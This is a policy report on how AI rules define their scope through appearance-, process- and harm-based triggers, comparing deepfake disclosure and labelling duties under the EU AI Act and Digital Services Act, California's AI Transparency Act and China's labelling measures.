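# Appearance, production process or harm: how AI rules decide what they cover

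## Three ways a rule can decide what it covers

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are the laws, agency regulations and company policies that place duties or prohibitions on people who build, supply or use AI systems. Some cover what the systems produce, such as pictures, voices and text, while others cover the systems themselves or the companies that develop them. The European Union, the United States, China and India all have such rules, but their coverage differs considerably.

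Each rule has a trigger, a test that decides whether the rule covers a given image, model or company. The trigger for a speed limit is driving faster than the posted number. Choosing a trigger for AI is harder because most of what lawmakers worry about, such as fraud or false news before an election, can also happen without AI, and most uses of AI do no such damage.

An appearance-based trigger covers an output because of how it looks or sounds, usually because it could pass as authentic. A process-based trigger covers an output or a model because of how it was made, for example with AI or with a given amount of computation. A harm-based trigger covers conduct because it caused harm or, in weaker versions, because harm was intended or likely. The terms "process-based" and "harm-based" come from research on labels. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025)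 compares process-based labels, which describe how a picture was made, with harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead. Lawmakers face a similar choice earlier, when they decide which pictures a rule covers.

### One video, several verdicts

Suppose a realistic video shows a mayor telling residents that the polling stations will close at noon, though the mayor never said this. Some residents believe the video, arrive too late and cannot vote. If the maker used a generative AI system, all three kinds of trigger cover the video.

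If the maker instead hired an impersonator and filmed the performance on a phone, residents would see much the same thing and lose their vote in the same way. The appearance-based and harm-based triggers would still apply, but a process-based trigger that depends on AI would not. The same would be true if the maker cut a genuine speech with ordinary editing software so that its meaning changed.

In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Vienna, Madrid and Budapest held video calls with someone posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Vienna's mayor noticed nothing and issued a press release about the conversation. Berlin's mayor said she had spoken with a deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation. Some experts doubted this, Meyer (2022) reported in *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe*. The journalist Daniel Laufer found that the published stills matched frames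 from an interview Klitschko had given in April, and suggested that the callers had cut the interview into snippets and reassembled them live. Under a rule limited to AI, the case would have depended on who was right. Madrid's city hall filed a police complaint for impersonation, which does not depend on the technique used.

During India's 2024 election campaign, synthetic videos that appeared to show two film actors endorsing a party drew police complaints. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the most influential clip was a genuine recording of a senior minister's speech, cut to reverse its meaning.

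Whether people believe a video can also affect whether a rule covers it. Suppose AI made the mayor's video but nobody falls for it. If the video is a crude cartoon, the appearance-based trigger no longer applies. If it looks real and residents disbelieve it only because the mayor is on live television at that moment, the appearance-based trigger will often still apply, since such tests tend to depend on how something would appear to a viewer, not how many viewers it fooled. The EU's AI Act, for instance, defines a "deep fake" as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles something existing and "would falsely appear" authentic or truthful. A strict harm-based trigger does not apply in either case, though a version based on intent might apply in both.

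### Proxies, and the two ways they err

The lawmaker in this example fears that people will form a false belief and act on it, but nobody can observe that when the video goes online. Lawmakers therefore usually target a proxy instead, a feature that an official, a platform or a court can observe and that tends to accompany the danger.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave a general account of this practice in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). A minimum driving age of sixteen stands in for responsible driving, though some fifteen-year-olds drive well and some adults drive badly. Schauer called these errors over-inclusion and under-inclusion. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it lets in bears and pigs. An under-inclusive AI rule leaves a loophole by missing something it was meant to reach, while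 an over-inclusive one covers things that do not pose the problem it is aimed at.

A process-based trigger produces both errors in the mayor's case. It misses the impersonator, but it covers a genuine speech if the mayor's staff used AI to remove background noise. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, lists subtitles, filters, voice correction and lighting among the uses of AI that may appear in an otherwise ordinary video. An appearance-based trigger covers the impersonator, but it may also cover a film drama about the mayor unless the rule takes account of what audiences expect from films. A harm-based trigger comes closest to the actual worry, but it relies on a proxy, which is the harm a claimant can prove in court. Many residents may be slightly misled without any of them having a provable loss.

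Lawmakers could instead leave out the proxy and order officials to prevent deception. Schauer compares a police officer who may fine only those who drive above 55 miles per hour with one who is told to "ensure safe driving". The broader instruction avoids errors of fit, but it moves the decision from the author of the rule to the officer. Drivers can also check a number more easily than they can guess an officer's view of safety. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, holds that legal definitions must let people determine with little effort, from information they typically have, whether a case falls under the rule. Schuett finds that the term "artificial intelligence" is too vague and over-inclusive to work well as a trigger, and recommends that lawmakers name the technical approaches, applications or capabilities that cause the risk.

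For Schauer, a proxy becomes a real rule only when decision-makers follow it even where it gives the wrong result. He also suggests, with some hesitation, that people applying a rule can more easily excuse a harmless case it covers than extend it to a harmful case it misses. Letting in a guide dog despite a ban on dogs seems a smaller assertion of authority than extending the ban to bears. If so, a court or platform can excuse at least some of the harmless cases an AI rule covers, but loopholes in the rule will tend to last until somebody rewrites the text.

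### Gaming

These errors would exist even if nobody reacted to the rule. A third problem is gaming, in which people change their conduct to fall outside a trigger without reducing the underlying risk.

In 1696 England began to tax houses by their number of windows, as a proxy for the owner's wealth. Collectors of an earlier tax on hearths had to enter the house, but anyone could count windows from the street. The number of windows was a poor measure of wealth, though. In tenements the assessors counted the windows of all the flats together, so poor families could pay a large share of their rent in tax, while the owners of very large houses typically paid no more than 5 percent. Oates and Schwab (2014), in *The Window Tax*, examined records of 493 dwellings in the town of Ludlow from 1747 to 1757. Owners then paid nothing for up to nine windows, and sixpence for every window once they had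 ten, so the tenth window cost them sixty pence a year. Of the houses, 18.4 percent had nine windows and 4.6 percent had ten. The rate rose again at fifteen windows, and 16.6 percent of houses had fourteen while 1.8 percent had fifteen.

In 1761 Parliament extended the window tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a second sample, of 170 houses from the following years, 28.2 percent had seven windows and 2.9 percent had eight, so the cluster had moved to just below the new threshold. Bricking up a window did not make owners poorer, but it left their tenants with less light and air.

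People can evade each kind of trigger in a different way. Under a process-based trigger, the maker of the mayor's video can hire a mimic instead of using AI. Under an appearance-based trigger, the maker can add a small disclaimer that disappears when others crop and repost the clip. A harm-based trigger is harder to avoid by changing the video's form, since the damage itself counts, but the maker can still post anonymously or from abroad. How often people evade a rule depends on how hard it is to get around. Hiring a convincing mimic takes time and talent, so an AI-only rule may still deter people who wouldn't go to that trouble.

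### Combining triggers

Many rules use more than one trigger, joined by "and" or "or". Adding a condition with "and" can only narrow a rule, while adding one with "or" can only widen it. The table shows how both designs apply to versions of the mayor's video.

| Version of the video | Falsely looks authentic | Made with AI | Caused harm | Rule requires all three | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
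| AI-generated, residents believe it | yes | yes | yes | covered | covered |
| Impersonator, residents believe it | yes | no | yes | not covered | covered |
| Genuine speech cut to change its meaning, residents believe it | yes | no | yes | not covered | covered |
| AI-generated and realistic, nobody believes it | yes | yes | no | not covered | covered |
| AI-generated cartoon, nobody believes it | no | yes | no | not covered | covered |
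| Genuine speech, AI removed the noise | no | yes | no | not covered | covered |

Three of the six videos caused residents to lose their vote. The rule that requires every condition covers one of those three and no harmless video. The rule that is met by any one condition covers all three, but also the cartoon, the cleaned-up speech and the video that nobody believed. Requiring every condition also makes a rule easier to evade, because the maker only has to avoid one condition and can pick the easiest. It makes enforcement harder too, because the enforcer has to prove each condition.

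Meta, the owner of Facebook, had a narrow Manipulated Media policy that covered only videos that AI had created or altered to show people saying words they had not said. Meta also considered the potential to mislead the average user a key characteristic of manipulated media. In May 2023 a user posted genuine footage of President Joe Biden, looped to make it look as though he was touching his adult granddaughter inappropriately. The editor had not used AI, the clip showed an act rather than words, and the loop was obvious. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, applied the policy as written and agreed in early 2024 that the clip could stay up. But it criticised the policy, finding no good reason to treat AI-made fakes differently from other fakes. It recommended that Meta cover altered content regardless of technique, state which harms it wanted to prevent, and label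 rather than remove misleading clips that broke no other rule.

The Board still supports rules based on how content is produced. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* (March 2026), it asked Meta to create a separate standard for AI-generated content, with rules on labels and on preserving information about origin. It also asked Meta to apply "High Risk" labels much more often. These requests are compatible if Meta has to keep records whenever content is AI-generated but has to add warnings only when there is a danger of deception.

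EU law contains two nearly identical definitions that differ on whether AI must be used. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) explain in *Drowning in AI Slop* that the AI Act's definition of a deep fake requires both a deceptive appearance and the use of AI. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, describes the same kind of deceptive content but covers manipulation by any technique. Under their reading, the re-cut speech falls outside the first definition but inside the second, because the edit changes its substance and is not a minor correction.

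Some rules add other triggers, such as a system's intended use, a tool's function or a company's size. For example, the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This report discusses these triggers below where laws combine them with appearance, process or harm.

### When each trigger applies, and who has to prove what

In the table, a rule that required both a deceptive appearance and actual harm would have covered exactly the three damaging videos. But such a rule can only apply after harm has occurred, which lawyers call ex post. A rule based on likely harm can apply ex ante, before any harm occurs, but then someone has to predict whether a video will cause harm. This is difficult because an AI video that residents will believe and one that nobody will believe can be identical files at upload.

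Process-based triggers can apply the earliest. A legislature can require a tool to mark everything it produces, or base duties on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, before anyone has used the model. But while the maker knows how something was produced, everyone else needs records or detection tools, and both are patchy. Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 pictures and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried detectable signs of AI origin, yet the platforms labelled only 36 of 59 uploads.

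Without such records, a dispute about process can come down to one person's word against another's. On 3 December 2026, a 23-second audio clip appeared on X in which a voice like that of Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass disparages immigrants. According to *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026), Bass called it an AI-generated fake, while a man who shared it said that multiple AI sources had verified it. Politicians may also dismiss authentic recordings as AI-generated, Sekwenz warns, and an AI-only rule gives them another reason to do so.

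An appearance-based rule can be applied without knowing who made a clip, since the clip is the main evidence. But it requires a judgment about how viewers would see the clip, and the outcome depends on which viewers are considered. Meta had the average user in mind. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 refer to the diversity of the likely audience, so Rijsbosch and colleagues judged posts from the perspective of a person with low digital literacy. Their annotators worked in pairs from a shared codebook and reached values of 0.59 to 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when two people always agree. That is respectable for research, but the annotators still disagreed on a fair number of posts.

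Harm-based rules require a victim and proof of what caused the harm. In September 2026 Bianca Motley Broom, the mayor of College Park, Georgia, said someone had used AI to doctor an image to show her kissing a man in a bar. *AI deepfake accusation in College Park part of national trend, experts say* (Williams, 2026) reported that vulgar comments about her followed online and that she was exploring legal options. Under a harm-based rule, she would typically have to find the person responsible and show what damage the image itself had done.

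In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gives four considerations for choosing between ex ante rules, which apply before any harm occurs, and liability afterwards: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits work poorly against an anonymous uploader with no money, which favours ex ante rules. If officials cannot tell in advance which clips will mislead people, that is a reason to wait. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that neither instrument alone produces the right amount of care and that using both is generally better.

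In the accidents Shavell studied, too much precaution mainly wastes money, but with videos of politicians it also suppresses legitimate speech. Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022), written about the Klitschko calls, urges authorities to investigate manipulated images that are used with malicious intent and lead to harm. It also notes that governments have criminalised satire of themselves on the pretext that it was "fake".

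## The European Union and California: marking AI output, and labelling only what looks real

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure but does not ban misleading pictures. Providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, must mark synthetic output in a form that software can read. Deployers, which use the systems professionally, must add a label that people can see or hear, but only to deep fakes and certain texts on matters of public interest.

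The marking duty in Article 50(2) depends on how the content was produced. A realistic fake of a mayor needs a mark, and so does a picture of a dragon, because an AI system made both. The labelling duty in Article 50(4) also depends on the use of AI, but for pictures, audio and video it adds a test of appearance, so the fake mayor needs a label and the dragon does not. The deployer cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark in place of a label, because viewers cannot see that mark without a tool.

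Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Pictures, audio and video from before August need no mark or label, but a deployer who publishes an old AI-written text after that date may have to label it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

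Article 50 leaves open how much editing counts and which viewers a clip has to mislead. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, answer these questions. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. Independent experts wrote the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which came out on 10 June and covers methods of marking and labelling. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply, and it offers deployers an optional EU icon in three variants.

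### When an edit becomes AI output

Article 50(2) also covers existing content that an AI system alters. Ordinary photo and sound editing now relies heavily on AI, so without exceptions the rule would cover a very large share of published media. The Act therefore exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. It also exempts uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

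The European Commission interprets standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. An edit no longer counts as standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its meaning, style or intent. The Commission's examples of standard edits include spelling correction, noise reduction, red-eye removal, face blurring, colourising black-and-white film and AI translation. Its examples of edits that need a mark include AI summaries, face replacement, composite pictures, changes to a person's body shape or skin colour, and the removal of people or objects where this changes what a picture conveys.

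Some of the Commission's examples of harmless edits fit the definition badly. Pixel filling, which extends an image to suit a wider format, generates content that was not there before. The Commission also treats deleting a background as a minor edit, but removing rows of empty seats from a photograph of a campaign speech changes what it conveys. The general test would probably treat that deletion as more than a minor edit, since the Commission asks for a case-by-case assessment of whether the meaning has changed. A newspaper picture editor can make that assessment, but a program that retouches millions of photographs cannot easily detect that the empty seats mattered.

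A cautious provider may respond by marking every edit. A retouched holiday photo and a fake image of a riot would then carry the same kind of mark, unless the mark also recorded what the system had done. According to Sekwenz, the March 2026 draft of the Code encouraged providers to record the type of operation for manipulated content.

The Commission also excludes several kinds of output from the marking duty, including source code, single words and captions, messages that pass only between machines, and intermediate stages of film or game production. Technical output for internal business use is also exempt if only a limited, pre-defined group of professionals will see it and nobody intends to share it outside the company. These exclusions are not among the three exceptions in Article 50(2). The Commission infers most of them from the duty's purpose of protecting people from deception, reasoning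 that content no person will interpret does not raise that problem. The exclusions fit Schauer's suggestion that harmless cases are easier to adjust. The Commission takes the opposite approach to deep fakes.

### Four criteria for a deep fake

The Commission breaks the Act's definition of a deep fake into four criteria, and content must meet all of them. The content must resemble its subject appreciably, which means a high level of similarity but not a perfect copy. The subject must be "existing". The subject must also be a person, object, place, entity or event, where "entity" means an animal or another living thing. The content must falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

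The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", although in ordinary language the word would seem to limit the definition to real people and things. A photorealistic portrait of a woman who never existed can therefore be a deep fake. The argument for this reading is that the Act is meant to reduce deception, and an invented eyewitness can mislead the public just as a copy of a real one can. But the word then excludes little beyond dragons, flying people and elephants driving cars. The reading also extends the rule to cases its text does not clearly cover, so a company facing a fine over an invented face could argue in court that the legislature had chosen a narrower word.

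Content meets the last criterion if it falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful. It is authentic if it has the source it purports to have, and truthful if what it conveys is correct. The Commission lists as a deep fake an AI-made video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the past year's results. Even if the results are accurate and the chief executive approved every word, the staff would wrongly believe they were watching a recording.

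The rule applies even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone. This makes it easier to enforce, because an authority can judge the clip and its setting without proving intent. It also means the rule covers harmless uses such as the congratulations video, which misleads the staff only about whether it was filmed.

The Commission's own examples show where it draws the line.

| A deep fake | Not a deep fake | What separates them |
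|---|---|---|
| AI video of someone resembling a politician, giving a speech | AI picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | Whether the scene could exist |
| Cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters discussing the news | AI voices for fictional characters in an audiobook, with no deception about the narrators | Whether listeners mistake who is speaking |
| AI picture of a product that makes it look better than it is | Real car in an advertisement with an AI-made landscape behind it | Whether buyers get a wrong idea of the product |
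| Digital replica of a dead actor in a film | Living actors filmed against an AI-made ancient city | Whether AI made an element central to the audience's perception |

The same edit can create a deep fake in one context and not in another. Removing a passer-by from a picture will often not create a deep fake, because the detail has little effect on whether a viewer takes the picture for authentic. Substantial AI editing of the background in a news photograph may create one. A photorealistic image is more likely to count as a deep fake, but photorealism alone is not conclusive.

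### Which viewers count

Article 50(1) separately requires that chatbot users be told they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission rejects this average-person test for deep fakes. Deployers must consider everyone who can foreseeably see the content, including children, elderly people and others with little experience of digital media. Content may be a deep fake even if it would mislead only these groups.

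On its own, the audience test could cover a great deal, because small children believe many things are real. The other criteria limit it. For example, the Commission does not consider an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese in human language to be a deep fake, because such mice could not exist, even though a four-year-old might believe it.

A more practical limit of the test is how far ahead a deployer must look. A company that shows a clip only to paying subscribers, or only in a staff newsletter, need not assume that the public will see it. If a subscriber reposts the clip elsewhere, the wider audience sees a video that the company had no duty to label for them. The limit is reasonable for an honest company, which cannot foresee every leak, but a dishonest one could publish to a small audience that knows the clip isn't real and wait for somebody to repost it.

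### Satire, art and fiction

Human Rights Watch's warning about governments that punish satire as "fake" applies to labelling too, because a large notice can ruin a joke or a film scene. Article 50(4) has a lighter rule for deep fakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. Without this rule, every film with a digitally de-aged actor would need the ordinary label.

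The European Commission reads "evidently" strictly. The genre must be clear from features such as exaggeration, from where the work appears or from what the audience expects there. Content that is ambiguous or mixes creative and informative purposes gets the ordinary label. A manipulated picture that clearly mocks a politician's decisions qualifies for the lighter regime. AI pictures that merely imply celebrities took part in activities that never happened do not qualify, and neither does a realistic AI video of Holocaust scenes on open social media.

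A strict reading makes it harder to call a false clip satire after the fact, since the joke must have been evident from the start. It also puts deadpan satire at a disadvantage, because such satire often works by briefly fooling some people, and the more convincing it is, the more likely its maker is to need a full label. A crude caricature may not count as a deep fake at all.

### Text that a person has reviewed

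Article 50(4) requires deployers to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, regardless of the text's appearance. The European Commission interprets those matters broadly, to include politics, public health and cultural developments that people may debate. Its examples of text that needs a label include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council decision and a storm warning that a weather service generates with AI and posts. The duty does not cover AI-written fantasy novels, or a news summary that a chatbot gives only to the user who asked for it, because that summary is not published. A chatbot could therefore give a thousand people the same wrong account of an election without triggering this duty, although the duties to mark the output and to tell users that they are dealing with a chatbot would still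 apply.

The label is unnecessary if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The condition makes sense because it gives readers someone to hold to account. But it also gives publishers a reason to claim a review that hardly took place. A label may put readers off, while a quick approval takes almost no effort, and the published article looks the same however long the editor spent on it.

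The Commission tries to prevent this by defining review strictly. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, and must at least check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or simply having an editorial policy does not count. If anyone uses AI to change the substance after sign-off, the exemption lapses. The public should be able to easily find the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible.

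That last demand is the only one a reader can check. To check the others, an authority would have to ask the publisher for evidence of how it reviewed the article, and it would need a reason to pick that article from thousands. Naming the person responsible may still have some effect, since an editor named on a site full of invented quotations risks their reputation. It will have less effect on a site that exists only to collect advertising money and can reopen under another name.

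The boundaries are unsettled, as the treatment of translation shows. The Commission lists AI translation among the minor edits that need no mark. But it also gives a translated article as an example of text that needs no label because a person has reviewed it, which suggests that an unreviewed translation would need a label.

### Private users and missing marks

The Act's labelling duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's examples include deep fakes of members of one's own household and deep fakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as professional, so an influencer with sponsors must label their deep fakes.

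If a resident with no political job and no income from posting made the false video about polling stations described in the previous section, the AI Act would not require them to label it, but a marketing firm that made an identical video would have to. Viewers would see no difference, so the exemption leaves a loophole in a rule about deception. It exists because a duty on every private user would bring millions of birthday jokes under the supervision of public authorities. Other laws, including election and defamation law, still apply to the resident. Labelling unlawful content does not make it lawful, which matters for the sexual images at issue in the EU's ban on nudification tools.

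The provider of the AI system must mark the resident's video even though the resident need not label it. Whether anyone can later detect the mark depends on what happens to the file. TechInformed reports that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes a technical standard for records of origin, acknowledges that people can remove this metadata. The outlet also describes a more durable C2PA method, which adds an invisible watermark or a digital fingerprint that can lead back to a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

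The Act requires marks to be robust as far as is technically feasible, and the Commission takes this to cover both common alterations and deliberate attacks. The Act places no duty on platforms that only pass content on, though the Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks. The system therefore depends on companies with no obligation under the Act, and tests by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which platforms labelled fewer than two-thirds of uploads, suggest that it can be unreliable.

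Open-source AI systems must comply with Article 50, but the maker of a freely available model that is not itself a complete system has no duty under it. A user with some technical skill can also download such a model and produce unmarked pictures at home.

### Deceptive media made with any tool

Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act contains the broader definition, which does not depend on AI. The article applies to very large platforms and search engines, not to the people who make the content, so it can cover the private resident's video.

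The platforms' duty is less direct than the deployers'. Article 35 requires them to reduce systemic risks, such as risks to elections, and lists prominent markings among the measures they may use. A platform can choose a different measure if it deals with the risk effectively. Article 35(1)(k) also mentions an easy way for users to indicate that an item is generated or manipulated. An impersonator filmed on a phone is still a hard case under this article, because it is doubtful whether plain footage of a real performance is "generated or manipulated".

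Platforms must file a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and a public EU database collects these statements. Sekwenz found about 153 million filed under the content type "Synthetic Media" between 25 September 2023 and 28 April 2026. About 130 million were for removals, about 19 million for demotions (showing an item to fewer people), and about 1.42 million, or less than 1 percent, for labels. In 98 percent of cases, the platform acted on its own initiative, not on a complaint.

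Sekwenz warns against concluding from these figures that platforms hardly label at all. The database counts statements, not separate items of content, and it depends on how platforms choose to report. It does not measure how much synthetic media exists, and a statement in this category does not prove that the platform acted because the content was synthetic. The figures also leave out any labels that platforms add without reporting them, and Sekwenz did not check the underlying records.

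The breakdown by platform supports that caution. Facebook filed about 118 million of the statements, Instagram about 31 million, and X and Threads most of the rest. These four account for nearly the whole total, so TikTok and YouTube filed almost none. Both carry plenty of AI video, which they probably report under other headings. The filtered list also includes the food delivery company Takeaway.com. The numbers therefore reflect Meta's reporting more than synthetic media in Europe. They also end before Article 50 took effect, so they can serve at most as a baseline.

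### California's hidden disclosures

California's AI Transparency Act became operative on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942, then passed AB 853 in 2025 to postpone it from January 2026. Throughout the Act, coverage depends on how content is made, regardless of whether a picture looks real or could mislead anyone.

In its original form, the California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in the state and had more than one million monthly visitors or users. Such a provider had three main duties:

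- It had to put a hidden disclosure, which the Act calls latent, into every image, video or audio file that its system created. The disclosure gave the provider's name, the system and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, as far as this was feasible and reasonable.
- It had to offer users the option of a visible disclosure, which the Act calls manifest.
- It had to provide a free tool with which anyone could check whether the provider's own system had made a file.

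Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that these duties did not cover text, so an AI-written news article needs a mark in Europe but not in California. The visible disclosure was also much weaker than Europe's label, because the user decided whether to add it and a person who sets out to deceive would decline. Each free tool recognised only its own provider's output. Someone who doubted a clip might have to try several providers' tools, and a negative result from all of them would still not prove that the clip was genuine.

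The user threshold spared small developers the cost of building such a tool, but it created a loophole, because a system's number of users has little to do with how much damage one of them can do. The law exempted a little-known voice-cloning site with 50,000 visitors but applied in full to a popular app for cartoon portraits.

AB 853 added duties for online platforms, sites that host AI systems, and device makers. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users must detect standard records of origin and show users what they indicate. Where technically feasible, these services must not knowingly strip the records. From the same date, websites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly host systems that fail to add hidden disclosures. The AI Act only encourages makers of downloadable models to include them.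 From 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must build new devices that embed a record of origin by default.

The duty on camera makers extends process-based disclosure to authentic recordings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) describes the state's plan as labelling all AI content as fake and much real content as real, and displaying both labels prominently. A label on real footage would help a politician whose genuine speech an opponent dismisses as AI-made. It would not help against the mayor's impersonator, because footage of the impersonation would be accurately labelled as captured by a phone, and some viewers might take that as proof that the mayor had spoken.

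### The amendments of September 2026

California rewrote much of the Act through SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the Act began to apply. The new law removed the threshold of one million users, so the duties now apply to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in the state. It narrowed the exemption for entertainment products to video games. It also removed the visible disclosure option, so the hidden disclosure is now the only one providers must add (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

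According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, had argued that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content suspect, whether or not either is true. This objection is stronger against partial labelling schemes, and stronger still against voluntary ones, because the most deceptive content is the least likely to carry a label. It also applies to Europe's duty, which binds professionals but not private users. Experiments can test how far viewers draw these conclusions.

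Without the optional visible label, someone in California who watches a fake video will usually notice nothing unless they run the file through a detection tool. From January, large platforms must show what the hidden record contains, but they can do so only if the record is still in the file when it reaches them. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* reproduces a further law that extends the ban on knowingly stripping records to files that users download from a platform. This law is narrower than the ban on deleting digital watermarks described in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). It binds large platforms, applies only to knowing removal where preservation is feasible, and excludes records that do not follow a recognised standard. A user who strips the record from a file at home before uploading it does not break this provision.

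SB 1000 also treats editing differently from the Commission. The bill's text, as published by CalMatters (2026), lists eight minor modifications that need no hidden disclosure: changes to brightness, contrast or colour, sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, conversion to another file format, and noise removal. A software company can build this list into its product without having to guess how an official will judge a picture's meaning.

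California's list of minor edits is a less accurate guide to which edits matter. Blurring a stranger's face is not on the list, so an AI tool that does it must add a disclosure in California, while the Commission counts it as a minor edit. Cropping is on the list without any condition, even when it removes the person who explains the scene. Read literally, the list also makes an AI edit that darkens a candidate's skin minor, because it is a change of colour, whereas the Commission names altered skin colour as a change that needs a mark.

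The table compares the European and Californian duties for several kinds of content as of December 2026. The Digital Services Act column shows whether a very large platform may have to distinguish the item as part of its duty to reduce risks.

| Content | EU: provider marks | EU: deployer labels | EU: platform measure | California: hidden disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI video of a mayor, by a marketing firm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
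| The same video, by a private person | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AI picture of a sphinx over the Eiffel Tower | yes | no | no | yes |
| Genuine speech recut with ordinary software | no | no | yes | no |
| Genuine speech, AI removed the noise | no | no | no | no |
| AI-written news article, nobody reviewed it | yes | yes | no | no |
| AI-written news article, an editor checked it | yes | no | no | no |

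*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker, includes a statement by the chairs of the group that wrote the Code's marking rules, who called those rules aligned with California's. The law actually took effect on August 2. One watermark and one set of metadata may largely satisfy both sets of rules for a company that makes image generators. The two systems differ more on what the public sees. Europe requires a visible label on content that could pass as real, while California will soon require a notice on any content that still carries a provenance record. China, which has its own visible and hidden labels, bases its rules more on how content was made than Europe does.

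Neither law has had much time to produce cases. In the EU, national authorities enforce Article 50, together with the Commission's AI Office for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and anyone may lodge a complaint. Systems from before August came under the marking duty only on 2 December. In California, the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act. SB 1000 also bars enforcers from continuing earlier lawsuits over conduct that the amended Act no longer prohibits, so a suit filed in August over a provider's failure to offer the visible option that month cannot continue.

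## China: labelling whatever AI produced

Chinese rules used to require a visible label mainly where synthetic content might confuse the public. Since September 2025 they have required a visible notice on nearly all AI content that people publish online, whether or not it could confuse anyone. The older test now applies only when an AI service generates a file, not when somebody uploads it to a platform.

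### From confusing content to AI content

China began with a regulation on online audio and video that took effect in January 2020. According to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), the regulation required prominent labels on inauthentic recordings made with deep learning or virtual reality.

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) extended the duty to text, pictures and virtual scenes from January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese term for generating or editing content with algorithms such as deep learning. Article 16 requires services to attach technical marks to everything their users produce or edit. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label for services that "might cause confusion or mislead the public". The article lists chatbots that imitate people, voice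 cloning, face swapping, realistic immersive scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. All other services only have to offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

Under Article 17, the need for a label depends on the service, not the individual picture. A face-swapping app needs labels because swapped faces can mislead, even if a particular picture would fool no one. The last item on the list could cover almost any generator, so the duty is limited mainly by the wording about confusion, which the provisions do not define.

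The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and three other government bodies issued the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025. The rules took effect on 1 September that year. They cover any text, image, audio, video, virtual scene or other information generated or synthesised with AI, regardless of its appearance.

Article 4 of the Measures brings back the confusion test by requiring visible ("explicit") labels only from AI services that fall under the old Article 17. Article 5 requires hidden ("implicit") labels in the metadata of every generated file. In theory, then, an image generator whose output could not confuse anyone would need only the hidden label. In practice, few generators could rely on this, because an annex to the accompanying national standard lists text-to-image, text-to-video and music generation among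 the typical services that may confuse the public. The annex is not binding, but a company that ignored it would have to explain why its pictures would not confuse people.

The Article 17 test no longer applies once somebody publishes the content. Article 6 requires platforms to put a visible notice beside any upload whose metadata identifies it as AI-generated, and Article 10 requires users to declare any AI content they post. Neither article refers to Article 17. A picture of a dragon generated without a visible label therefore gets one on Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok.

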